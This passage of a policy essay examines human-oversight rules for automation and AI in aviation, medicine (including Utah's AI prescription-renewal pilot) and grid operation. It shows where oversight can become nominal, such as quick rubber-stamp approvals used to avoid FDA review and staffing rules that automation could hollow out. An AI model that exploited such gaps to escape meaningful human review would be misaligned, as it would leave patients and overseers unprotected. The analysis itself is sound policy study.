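That finding does not show that eMCO is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the study could not judge how well those systems work. EASA also restricts its conclusion to current cockpit designs. The two-pilot rule held because the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to change it. That burden will give the rule less protection once a manufacturer has a good system and is willing to show it.

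The study was also less open to outside criticism than a study of its importance should have been. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* that EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website and kept the project out of public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, along with pilots' unions, airlines and regulators.

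Single-pilot operations (SiPO) face greater obstacles. A pilot could collapse seconds before landing, so the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues infer that an airliner fit for one pilot would need to be able to fly without any. The pilot would mostly monitor, and would be needed mainly for decisions nobody had foreseen.

They also cite American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airlines, a pilot became incapacitated in 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Small charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways, but the difference in outcomes is hard to explain without the second pilot.

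### What happened after the study

Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reports the finding as a halt until new technology arrives. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for some years.

EASA has not abandoned the idea of smaller crews. Its rulemaking now focuses on a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, starting in aircraft with two pilots. Experience from those flights would show whether the technology is good enough to support smaller crews. This approach will probably bring more automation into two-pilot cockpits, which the two-pilot rule permits, and produce the evidence a manufacturer would need to argue for removing the second pilot.

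Airbus set out its aims for eMCO in a 2022 presentation that Rutten and colleagues summarise. They include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, helping the pilot with system failures, and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims closely match the problems the study found, so Airbus and the researchers seem to agree about what needs solving, but they differ on whether the solutions exist.

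The unions oppose extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) altogether. In August 2025 the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to ICAO's assembly. It argues that eMCO solves no safety problem and that the real motive is to cut labour costs, though it also predicts that eMCO would raise airlines' costs overall. One of its better points is that junior pilots learn much of the job by flying beside experienced ones, and long periods alone would reduce that.

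The EASA study partly supports the unions on the financial question. It assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so it projected no savings from longer duty periods. That could change if regulators later relaxed those limits for eMCO flights.

According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' two-pilot campaign on 6 December 2026, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and ground staff. Pilots' obvious interest in keeping their jobs doesn't make their safety argument wrong. It does mean that an organised group would lose income if the staffing rule were dropped, which is true of few oversight mandates.

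### What the US Congress did in 2026

American pilots have used that influence in Congress before. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to fund research into single-pilot cargo aircraft. As SMART Union reported at the time, pilots' unions jointly opposed the provision, and the final law left it out.

In early 2026 the unions won support in Congress for the two-pilot rule. ALPA's *Congress Ends Shutdown, Passes Landmark Aviation Safety Bill with Key Pilot Provisions* (2026) describes that year's funding package as directing the FAA to ensure at least two qualified, rested pilots on commercial flight decks at all times.

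The text more modestly provides that the money "shall not support reductions in flight deck crew" on scheduled airlines, as quoted in View from the Wing's *Must-Pass Shutdown Funding Bill Sneaks In Airline Policy Changes*. This wording appears in an explanatory statement that accompanied the law, and ALPA (2025) itself had called the earlier House version "report language".

Such statements don't bind an agency as a statute does. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that instructions about spending in committee reports create no legal duty. Agencies usually follow them anyway because the same committees decide next year's budget. The 2026 text also applied only to funding for the year that ended on 30 September 2026, so Congress would have to repeat it every year to keep it in effect.

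View from the Wing, a blog by the travel writer Gary Leff, objects that the text stops the FAA from studying safer ways of organising the cockpit. That seems overstated, because the FAA can still study automation that helps two pilots. But the wording does discourage research into whether one pilot is enough, and without that research the burden of proof stays on supporters of single-pilot flight, as the unions want.

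### Forty years of exemptions for business jets

Staffing rules can also weaken one exemption at a time. Several older Cessna Citation business jets legally require two pilots. Starting in 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let trained pilots fly them alone, partly to save operators money and partly to collect data that might support changing the rule generally.

The FAA ended single-pilot training exemptions in September 2026. *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes incomplete records, improper checks of pilots and some falsified paperwork. Of one group of 14 training companies with exemptions, 13 had lost theirs or been refused an extension because they broke the conditions or didn't answer the FAA's questions.

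The notice also reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. This is weaker evidence for a second pilot than the failures of compliance, because both groups had a single pilot. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, so jets that flew more hours would look more dangerous.

*Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that within weeks, industry groups asked the FAA to delay. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by late October, the FAA's head was open to restoring single-pilot flying by another route that would require applicants to show equivalent safety through extra training and perhaps changes to the aircraft.

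None of this affected airliners, where the hundreds of people on board would eventually notice a missing pilot. A staffing rule is easier to enforce than a rule about attention or understanding because an inspector only has to count the crew, but someone must be present to do the counting.

### How regulators certify automation

If the crew rule doesn't limit what automation does in flight, the remaining limit is certification, in which a regulator approves an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. American and European rules for large aircraft rank each possible failure by its worst effect and require more severe failures to be rarer.

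| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much more work, or a clear loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Regulators assumed that any of 100 different failures might destroy an aircraft, so they divided $10^{-7}$ by 100 to get $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

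Nobody can confirm such a number by test flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take some 340 years. Manufacturers instead combine parts whose reliability they can measure. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

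$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}.$$

That result assumes that the two computers fail independently. If 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both computers, the probability of losing both rises to about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher. Aircraft makers therefore often give backup computers different processors and software written by separate teams. People in aviation have probably thought harder about correlated failure than those in any other sector with oversight mandates.

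But the analysis concerns one aircraft at a time, while thousands of aircraft may share the same design. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft because intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. Airlines fixed most of them within days, often by returning to an older version of the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

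How a failure is classified often depends on how pilots are assumed to respond. Boeing's 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing connected MCAS to only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

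During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and parts of the FAA did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and they did much of the certification work.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators worldwide grounded the fleet.

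Both aircraft had two qualified pilots, so both flights complied with the crew rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing in effect overestimated the share of errors that pilots would catch, because it tested them in easier conditions than they would face.

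The second pilot was still worth having. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the spare seat, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. A person who has time to think can save an aircraft from automation that should never have passed review, but a safety case should not rely on this.

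MCAS was ordinary software, far simpler than modern AI. Its review failed partly because the FAA lacked the staff and information to check what Boeing had done. Certification is a kind of approval rule, but it applies to each design rather than each decision, so one mistaken approval put the same flaw into hundreds of aircraft. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose and the assumptions they may make about pilots.

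### Certifying AI

Machine learning fits badly into the certification system for aviation software. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace code back to written requirements, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers cannot point to the lines of code that implement a given requirement.

EASA has been developing an alternative that ranks AI by how much authority it leaves to people.

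- At level 1 the system gives a person information or advice, and the person decides.
- Level 2 systems can also act, but a person directs or supervises them and can take over.
- At level 3 the system decides and acts by itself. A person can intervene only when it raises an alert, or not at all.

In November 2025 EASA published its first detailed proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. It covers level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, and sets out how developers should show that the training data are adequate, that the system performs as intended, and that people can work with it. EASA also intends the proposal to reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which do not bind aviation directly.

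The proposal offers no route to approval at level 3. Until it does, it limits delegation in normal flight more directly than the two-pilot rule, because it restricts what the AI may do and not just who must be present. The limit is weaker because level 2 already lets an AI system fly the aircraft under supervision, and because the scheme does not cover conventional software. Rutten and colleagues note that some small aircraft already have a system that lands the aircraft automatically if it determines that the pilot is unable to fly.

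### Aircraft outside the crew rule

Legislators wrote the two-pilot rule for airliners, so companies that want to fly with fewer pilots can build other kinds of aircraft. In 2023, China's regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, an electric air taxi that carries two passengers with no pilot on board.

The change in scale is clearer with drones. The basic American rule for small drones forbids one person to operate more than one at a time, so it sets a minimum staffing level, as the two-pilot rule does for airliners. But the FAA can waive it, and delivery companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight have obtained permission for one person to watch several at once.

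In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace many of these individual permissions with a general rule. "Flight coordinators", who would not need an FAA pilot's certificate, would oversee largely automated flights. A basic permit would cap a delivery company's fleet at 100 drones in active use, and a company that wanted more would need a certificate and closer FAA supervision.

When one person supervises many aircraft, the staffing rule becomes an override rule. Suppose a coordinator is responsible for 20 drones that each need a minute of attention an hour. That takes up a comfortable third of the coordinator's time. But if satellite navigation interference affects all 20 at once and each takes two minutes to handle, the last one waits 38 minutes, longer than many delivery drones can stay in the air. Designers therefore program the drones to return or land without help, so the fallback is also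 automated.

One version of SiPO would bring the same arrangement to airliners. An operator on the ground would replace the second pilot, watching several flights and giving one of them full attention when its pilot needed help. If a shared fault affected five of those flights at once, four pilots would have no help from the ground.

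## Medicine: when a clinician must review the machine

Medicine has no general counterpart to the two-pilot rule. In the United States, two bodies of law determine whether a clinician must check an AI system's work. Federal device law regulates the safety and effectiveness of products, while state licensing law regulates people and reserves acts such as prescribing for licence holders.

Device law does not generally require a human reviewer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it, can authorise software that reaches a conclusion without a clinician if the evidence supports that use. Human review matters in device law mostly because software that a clinician can check may not count as a device.

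### The exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some decision support software, which advises clinicians, out of the legal definition of a device. The law firm Covington lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
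4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third.

The fourth criterion concerns whether the software lets a doctor review the reasons for its recommendation. It doesn't oblige the doctor to read them, spend a minimum time on them, or record having done so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that an overseer be able to step in.

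Suppose a company sells software that chooses the dose of a blood thinner. If the software sends the order directly to the pharmacy, it is a medical device, and the company must meet FDA requirements. If it instead shows a doctor the same dose, with the guideline and patient data behind it, and waits for approval, it may be exempt. The company therefore has a reason to require a doctor's approval, even if that approval takes two seconds. If doctors accepted 99 of every 100 doses that quickly, the two versions would treat patients almost identically, but only the first would face FDA scrutiny.

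European law avoids this incentive because, under the European Commission's draft guidelines described earlier, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Congress had a reasonable motive for the American approach, since a doctor who can see the software's reasoning can use it much like a textbook, which needs no FDA license. The FDA could also argue that a product built for two-second approvals was never intended for independent review. But to do so, it would have to examine how hospitals use a product whose maker may never have applied to the agency.

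### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA revised its interpretation of the four criteria on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation, though Covington finds that most of the earlier policy remains.

The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options, which forced developers to pad the list when only one treatment made sense. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" (a term the agency has not defined) and the tool meets the other criteria.

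Giving a doctor a single option is better medicine than padding the list, but it also makes review easier to rush, because the doctor can simply agree instead of choosing between several. The FDA also became more tolerant of risk scores. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results and lifestyle.

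A third change covers software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to regulate such software if a clinician is in the loop and the software doesn't analyse the image itself.

The FDA kept its strict treatment of time-critical decisions. In 2022 it had excluded software for such decisions under the third criterion, which critics said the statute did not support. It has now moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation. Cooley reports that the FDA's examples of devices include software whose recommendations need a response within 24 hours. Covington still finds it unclear which decisions count as "time-critical".

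Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The source is odd, but the concern is sound. Wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier, and their cases were not emergencies.

None of this requires a human to make urgent decisions. The FDA must assess an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because clinicians may have no time to check it. The guidance never mentions AI, so a developer whose language model writes plausible reasons for its advice cannot be sure whether those reasons let a doctor "independently review" that advice.

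### A device that decides alone

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retina, and the software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to repeat the screening in 12 months.

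The maker tested the software on 900 patients at ten clinics. It correctly identified 87.4 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those who did not. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the software would find about 175 of them, miss 25 and wrongly refer 84 of the other 800. Specialists would then see 259 patients instead of 1,000, so the same number of specialists could serve almost four times as many people.

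The FDA's authorisation limits the software to screening for one disease in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. The software cannot treat anyone, but no law caps how many patients it may screen. As with an aircraft design, one authorisation covers every copy, so any flaw the FDA missed would be in all of them.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

A device that can give only two results is much easier to test than a language model that can discuss any illness. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a grid that grades risk on two scales. One is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts. For a blood pressure drug, its four levels might look like this:

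- **Non-directive:** the software explains what the drug does.
- **Action-directing:** it advises a doctor to renew the prescription.
- **Action-taking with supervision:** it renews the prescription while a health professional supervises.
- **Fully autonomous:** it renews the prescription by itself.

In Lenz's description, the grid does not reserve even the most severe decisions for people. Human supervision lowers the assessed risk, which could reduce the evidence the maker needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open how much evidence each combination would need and which tools are devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), patients may need more protection than clinicians because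 they are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating AI devices, similar to how doctors are evaluated (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). A device would take standard tests of knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results with real patient data, for instance by running the device silently beside clinicians and comparing its decisions with theirs. After approval, clinicians might review samples of its work.

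The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. The trade would shift human effort from checking each decision to watching trends, which does little to limit the volume of decisions.

One of the proposals is relevant to correlated failure because many medical products will run on a few general-purpose models from other companies. The FDA asks how manufacturers would detect and respond to changes in these models, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information for device makers to cite. Such filings would not stop a supplier's change to a model from simultaneously altering every device that uses it.

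The FDA's announcement opened a public consultation but did not launch a pilot programme for generative AI devices. The agency states on the page accompanying the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, so for now Utah is providing more practical experience of autonomous prescribing than the federal government.

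### Utah's legal waiver

American prescription law is an approval rule because a licensed person must authorise a prescription before a pharmacist fills it. A renewal after the refills run out counts as a new authorisation. In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could take over part of this work. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the arrangement the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

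Utah left its prescribing law unchanged and relied on a 2024 statute that lets its AI office temporarily waive legal requirements for companies that want to test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorise prescription renewals for 12 months, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful conduct.

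In the contract, Utah also agrees not to discipline doctors who have no contact with the patient and take part "solely by being the named prescriber" on a prescription the AI has authorised. The contract therefore openly provides for a nominal reviewer, which a company elsewhere might hide.

The waiver does not change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the state waiver and on the federal government not intervening, and either government could end it without passing a law.

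### How a renewal works

The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system and can ask a Doctronic doctor to review it.

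The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the list has since shrunk by one. In the same memo, the office describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list, three that prevent clots and a common diuretic.

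Human review falls away in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, after issue |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 percent sample in the second phase, but the contract allows sampling only in the third.

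In phase one, a doctor must approve each renewal before the patient gets the pills. Doctors still review every renewal in phase two, so the change saves them no time, but a patient may already be taking the pills when a doctor objects. By phase three, prescribers no longer have to approve renewals, and the pharmacist is the only person who necessarily handles the prescription before the patient does.

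### The first five months

The state published early results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31 percent of the escalations too cautious.

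These figures are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The 97 percent figure is generous because a second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had doubted, but nobody rechecked those the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is a fairer comparison, though two doctors who see the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

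About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also reports that outside testers had found weaknesses an attacker might exploit. The state has since begun an independent review of the data.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, or a treatment may have stopped working. Patients who refill without that assessment can stay on outdated therapy for years.

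The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

That reply is convincing about phase one, but the board's argument was about refills without a doctor's judgement, which phase three is meant to allow. For that phase, the state says the pilot will advance only if each earlier phase proves safe. The 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

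The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after launch. Utah has meanwhile approved other projects. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by 9 October there were four such pilots and two of the state's large health systems had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

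Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Utah examined Nolla as a separate product, so its approval doesn't quite fit that description. But in April the state told the licensing board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions, and offered this limit as a safeguard. Less than six months later, it allowed another company's AI to start them.

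### How many more patients each doctor could cover

A 10 percent sample sounds as though it would let the same doctors cover ten times as many patients. It would not, because escalated cases also need a doctor. If the AI escalates a share $a$ of requests and doctors sample a share $s$ of the rest, the number of human checks per request is

$$a + s(1-a).$$

Of 1,000 requests at the pilot's early rates, 280 go to a doctor and the AI renews 720. Sampling a tenth of the AI's renewals adds 72 checks, so doctors review 352 requests in total. They can therefore handle about 2.8 times as many requests as in phase one.

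| Share escalated | Share of the rest sampled | Checks per 1,000 requests | Requests per doctor, relative to phase one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 100% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 28% | 10% | 352 | 2.8 |
| 28% | 5% | 316 | 3.2 |
| 28% | None | 280 | 3.6 |
| 19.3% | 10% | 274 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 10% | 145 | 6.9 |

The fifth row shows capacity without the 31 percent of escalations that doctors thought too cautious. Removing those escalations raises capacity slightly more than abolishing the sample, so the main limit on the AI's share of the work is the escalation rate, not the sampling rate that the contract fixes. For now, the company and the regulator differ on whether to lower the escalation rate. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said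 it was in no hurry to reduce it.

These figures hold only if every check takes the same time. If an escalated case takes twice as long as a routine one, capacity in phase three only doubles.

Sampling also catches few mistakes. In about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals (3 percent), neither doctor approved on the information available. A doctor reviewing a random tenth of the renewals would see about two of these, after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

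If the service grew until phase three fully occupied its doctors and the AI then failed, they could personally review only about a third of the requests. Utah pharmacists may, however, give an emergency supply of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. That rule predates the pilot and isn't about AI, but it would give patients and clinics several weeks to recover from the failure.

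### The case for wider access

Requiring human approval can delay prescription renewals. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The AI office's May memo cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI system could renew an eligible prescription in minutes.

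The memo's best argument is that the human review the AI would replace is often cursory. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. A system that asks every patient about side effects and interactions may well be more careful than a tired doctor with a full queue. If so, the approval rule protected patients less than the board's letter implies and limited delegation less than its wording suggests.

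The memo acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A patient's history matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose may depend on how kidney function or blood pressure has changed. A record of dispensed drugs doesn't show those changes, and one online conversation may not reveal them. The memo still recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or see a doctor by video, since a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

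Supporters also cite an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Faster renewals cannot help people who stop because of side effects, and they do little for those who can't afford the drug. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits; it had scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases.

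### States that reserve decisions for licensed people

Other states, by contrast, have added requirements for human review. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed doctors or other qualified professionals to refuse cover because they judge care medically unnecessary. They must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such refusals personally, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

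These laws are approval rules aimed at the practice that Cigna made notorious, and they increase the time a lawful review should take. They apply only to refusals, so they limit delegation for only part of claims review, and an insurer can still let software approve any number of claims. This is a sensible way to protect patients, since a wrong refusal hurts them more than a wrong approval.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on psychotherapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Under such laws, the supply of therapy cannot grow faster than the supply of therapists, even if AI becomes capable of providing it.

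Utah, by contrast, approved an AI pilot for renewing mental health prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health care that affects up to 500,000 residents. The argument for access is strongest in mental health, because a strict limit on AI therapy leaves some people with no therapy at all. Many of them will probably turn to general-purpose chatbots, which can fall outside the Illinois law as long as nobody offers them as therapy.

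All of these laws assume that licence holders are human. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note, observes that some states have started to make this explicit. Since January 2026, for example, Oregon has barred a "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. The ban covers only the title, so software can still do a nurse's work under another name. Utah's slides list "physician licensure" among the long-term models for regulating medical AI, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school and a "digital residency" under state supervision. If a state licensed an AI system this way, a law reserving a decision for "a licensed physician" might no longer require a human to make it.

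## Electricity grids: certified operators and automatic control

A binding standard requires a certified operator at every control-room position for North America's high-voltage grid. Unlike aviation's two-pilot rule, it does not fix the number of positions. Automatic controls have handled the fastest parts of the work for decades.

### Who runs the grid

Generation has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much. Three kinds of organisation manage the grid in real time. A balancing authority matches generation to demand in its area, a transmission operator keeps flows and voltages on the lines within safe limits, and a reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct the other two. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic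 states, does all three jobs.

The rules for this work were voluntary before the blackout of 14 August 2003. That afternoon, the alarm software failed in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy, and the operators didn't notice. Over the next two hours, power lines touched overgrown trees and switched off one after another. The cascade that followed cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada in about seven minutes. A joint US-Canadian government investigation concluded that operators might have prevented the cascade by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time.

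The investigators' first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts and enforces the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC's *Monitoring System Conditions*, for example, proposed to send back NERC's revisions to the operating standards. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

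### What the standards require of people

PER-003, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, comes closest to a staffing rule. Balancing authorities, transmission operators and reliability coordinators must staff their "Real-time operating positions" with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Compliance is easy to inspect because the company must keep a list of positions, the shift schedules and the certificate numbers. Leaving a position without a certified operator always counts as a severe violation.

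However, the company draws up the list of positions, and PER-003 sets no minimum number of operators, unlike the US rules for nuclear control rooms. Covering one position around the clock (168 hours a week) takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six once leave and training are included. A control room with six positions therefore employs about 30 certified operators. If AI let one person do the work of all six positions, the company could cut its staff to five or six operators and still comply. PER-003 would then guarantee only one qualified person in the room, who may be unable to run the grid manually without help.

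A footnote lets uncertified "personnel" do reliability work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. If an AI system counted as personnel, one operator could not supervise AI systems at several positions. But "personnel" ordinarily means people, and control rooms have long used software for such tasks without treating it as staff.

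NERC's training standard, *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005), requires a systematic training programme for operators, including emergency practice on simulators for those whose decisions could set off or stop a cascading outage. In its petition for the standard, NERC extended the training duty to local control-room staff who can operate transmission lines independently, and to support staff who plan outages or calculate operating limits. The extension excludes field crews, who operate switches on site.

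TOP-001, NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, also requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to maintain the reliability of its area "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Power plants and local distribution companies must obey those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. IRO-001 places a similar duty to act on reliability coordinators, as NERC explained in its petition for that standard.

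These duties fall on companies. An older standard, PER-001, required companies to give their operating personnel the responsibility and authority to take real-time action, but NERC retired it when it rewrote the operating standards in the 2010s. TOP-001 still gives individual operators one specific power, to approve planned outages and maintenance of the control and monitoring equipment they rely on. An operator can therefore stop the IT department from taking a monitoring tool offline during a storm. This power does not restrict what the equipment does automatically while it is running.

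NERC's glossary also defines a control centre partly by whether it hosts operating personnel. A company that fully automated a site and removed its staff could argue that the site was no longer a control centre and that the duties attached to the term no longer applied. This argument would be hard to make for a transmission operator's only control room, since PER-003 requires certified people there. It is more plausible for a company that runs several wind farms remotely, because PER-003 does not apply to companies that only operate generators.

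### Whether an AI system may dispatch power plants

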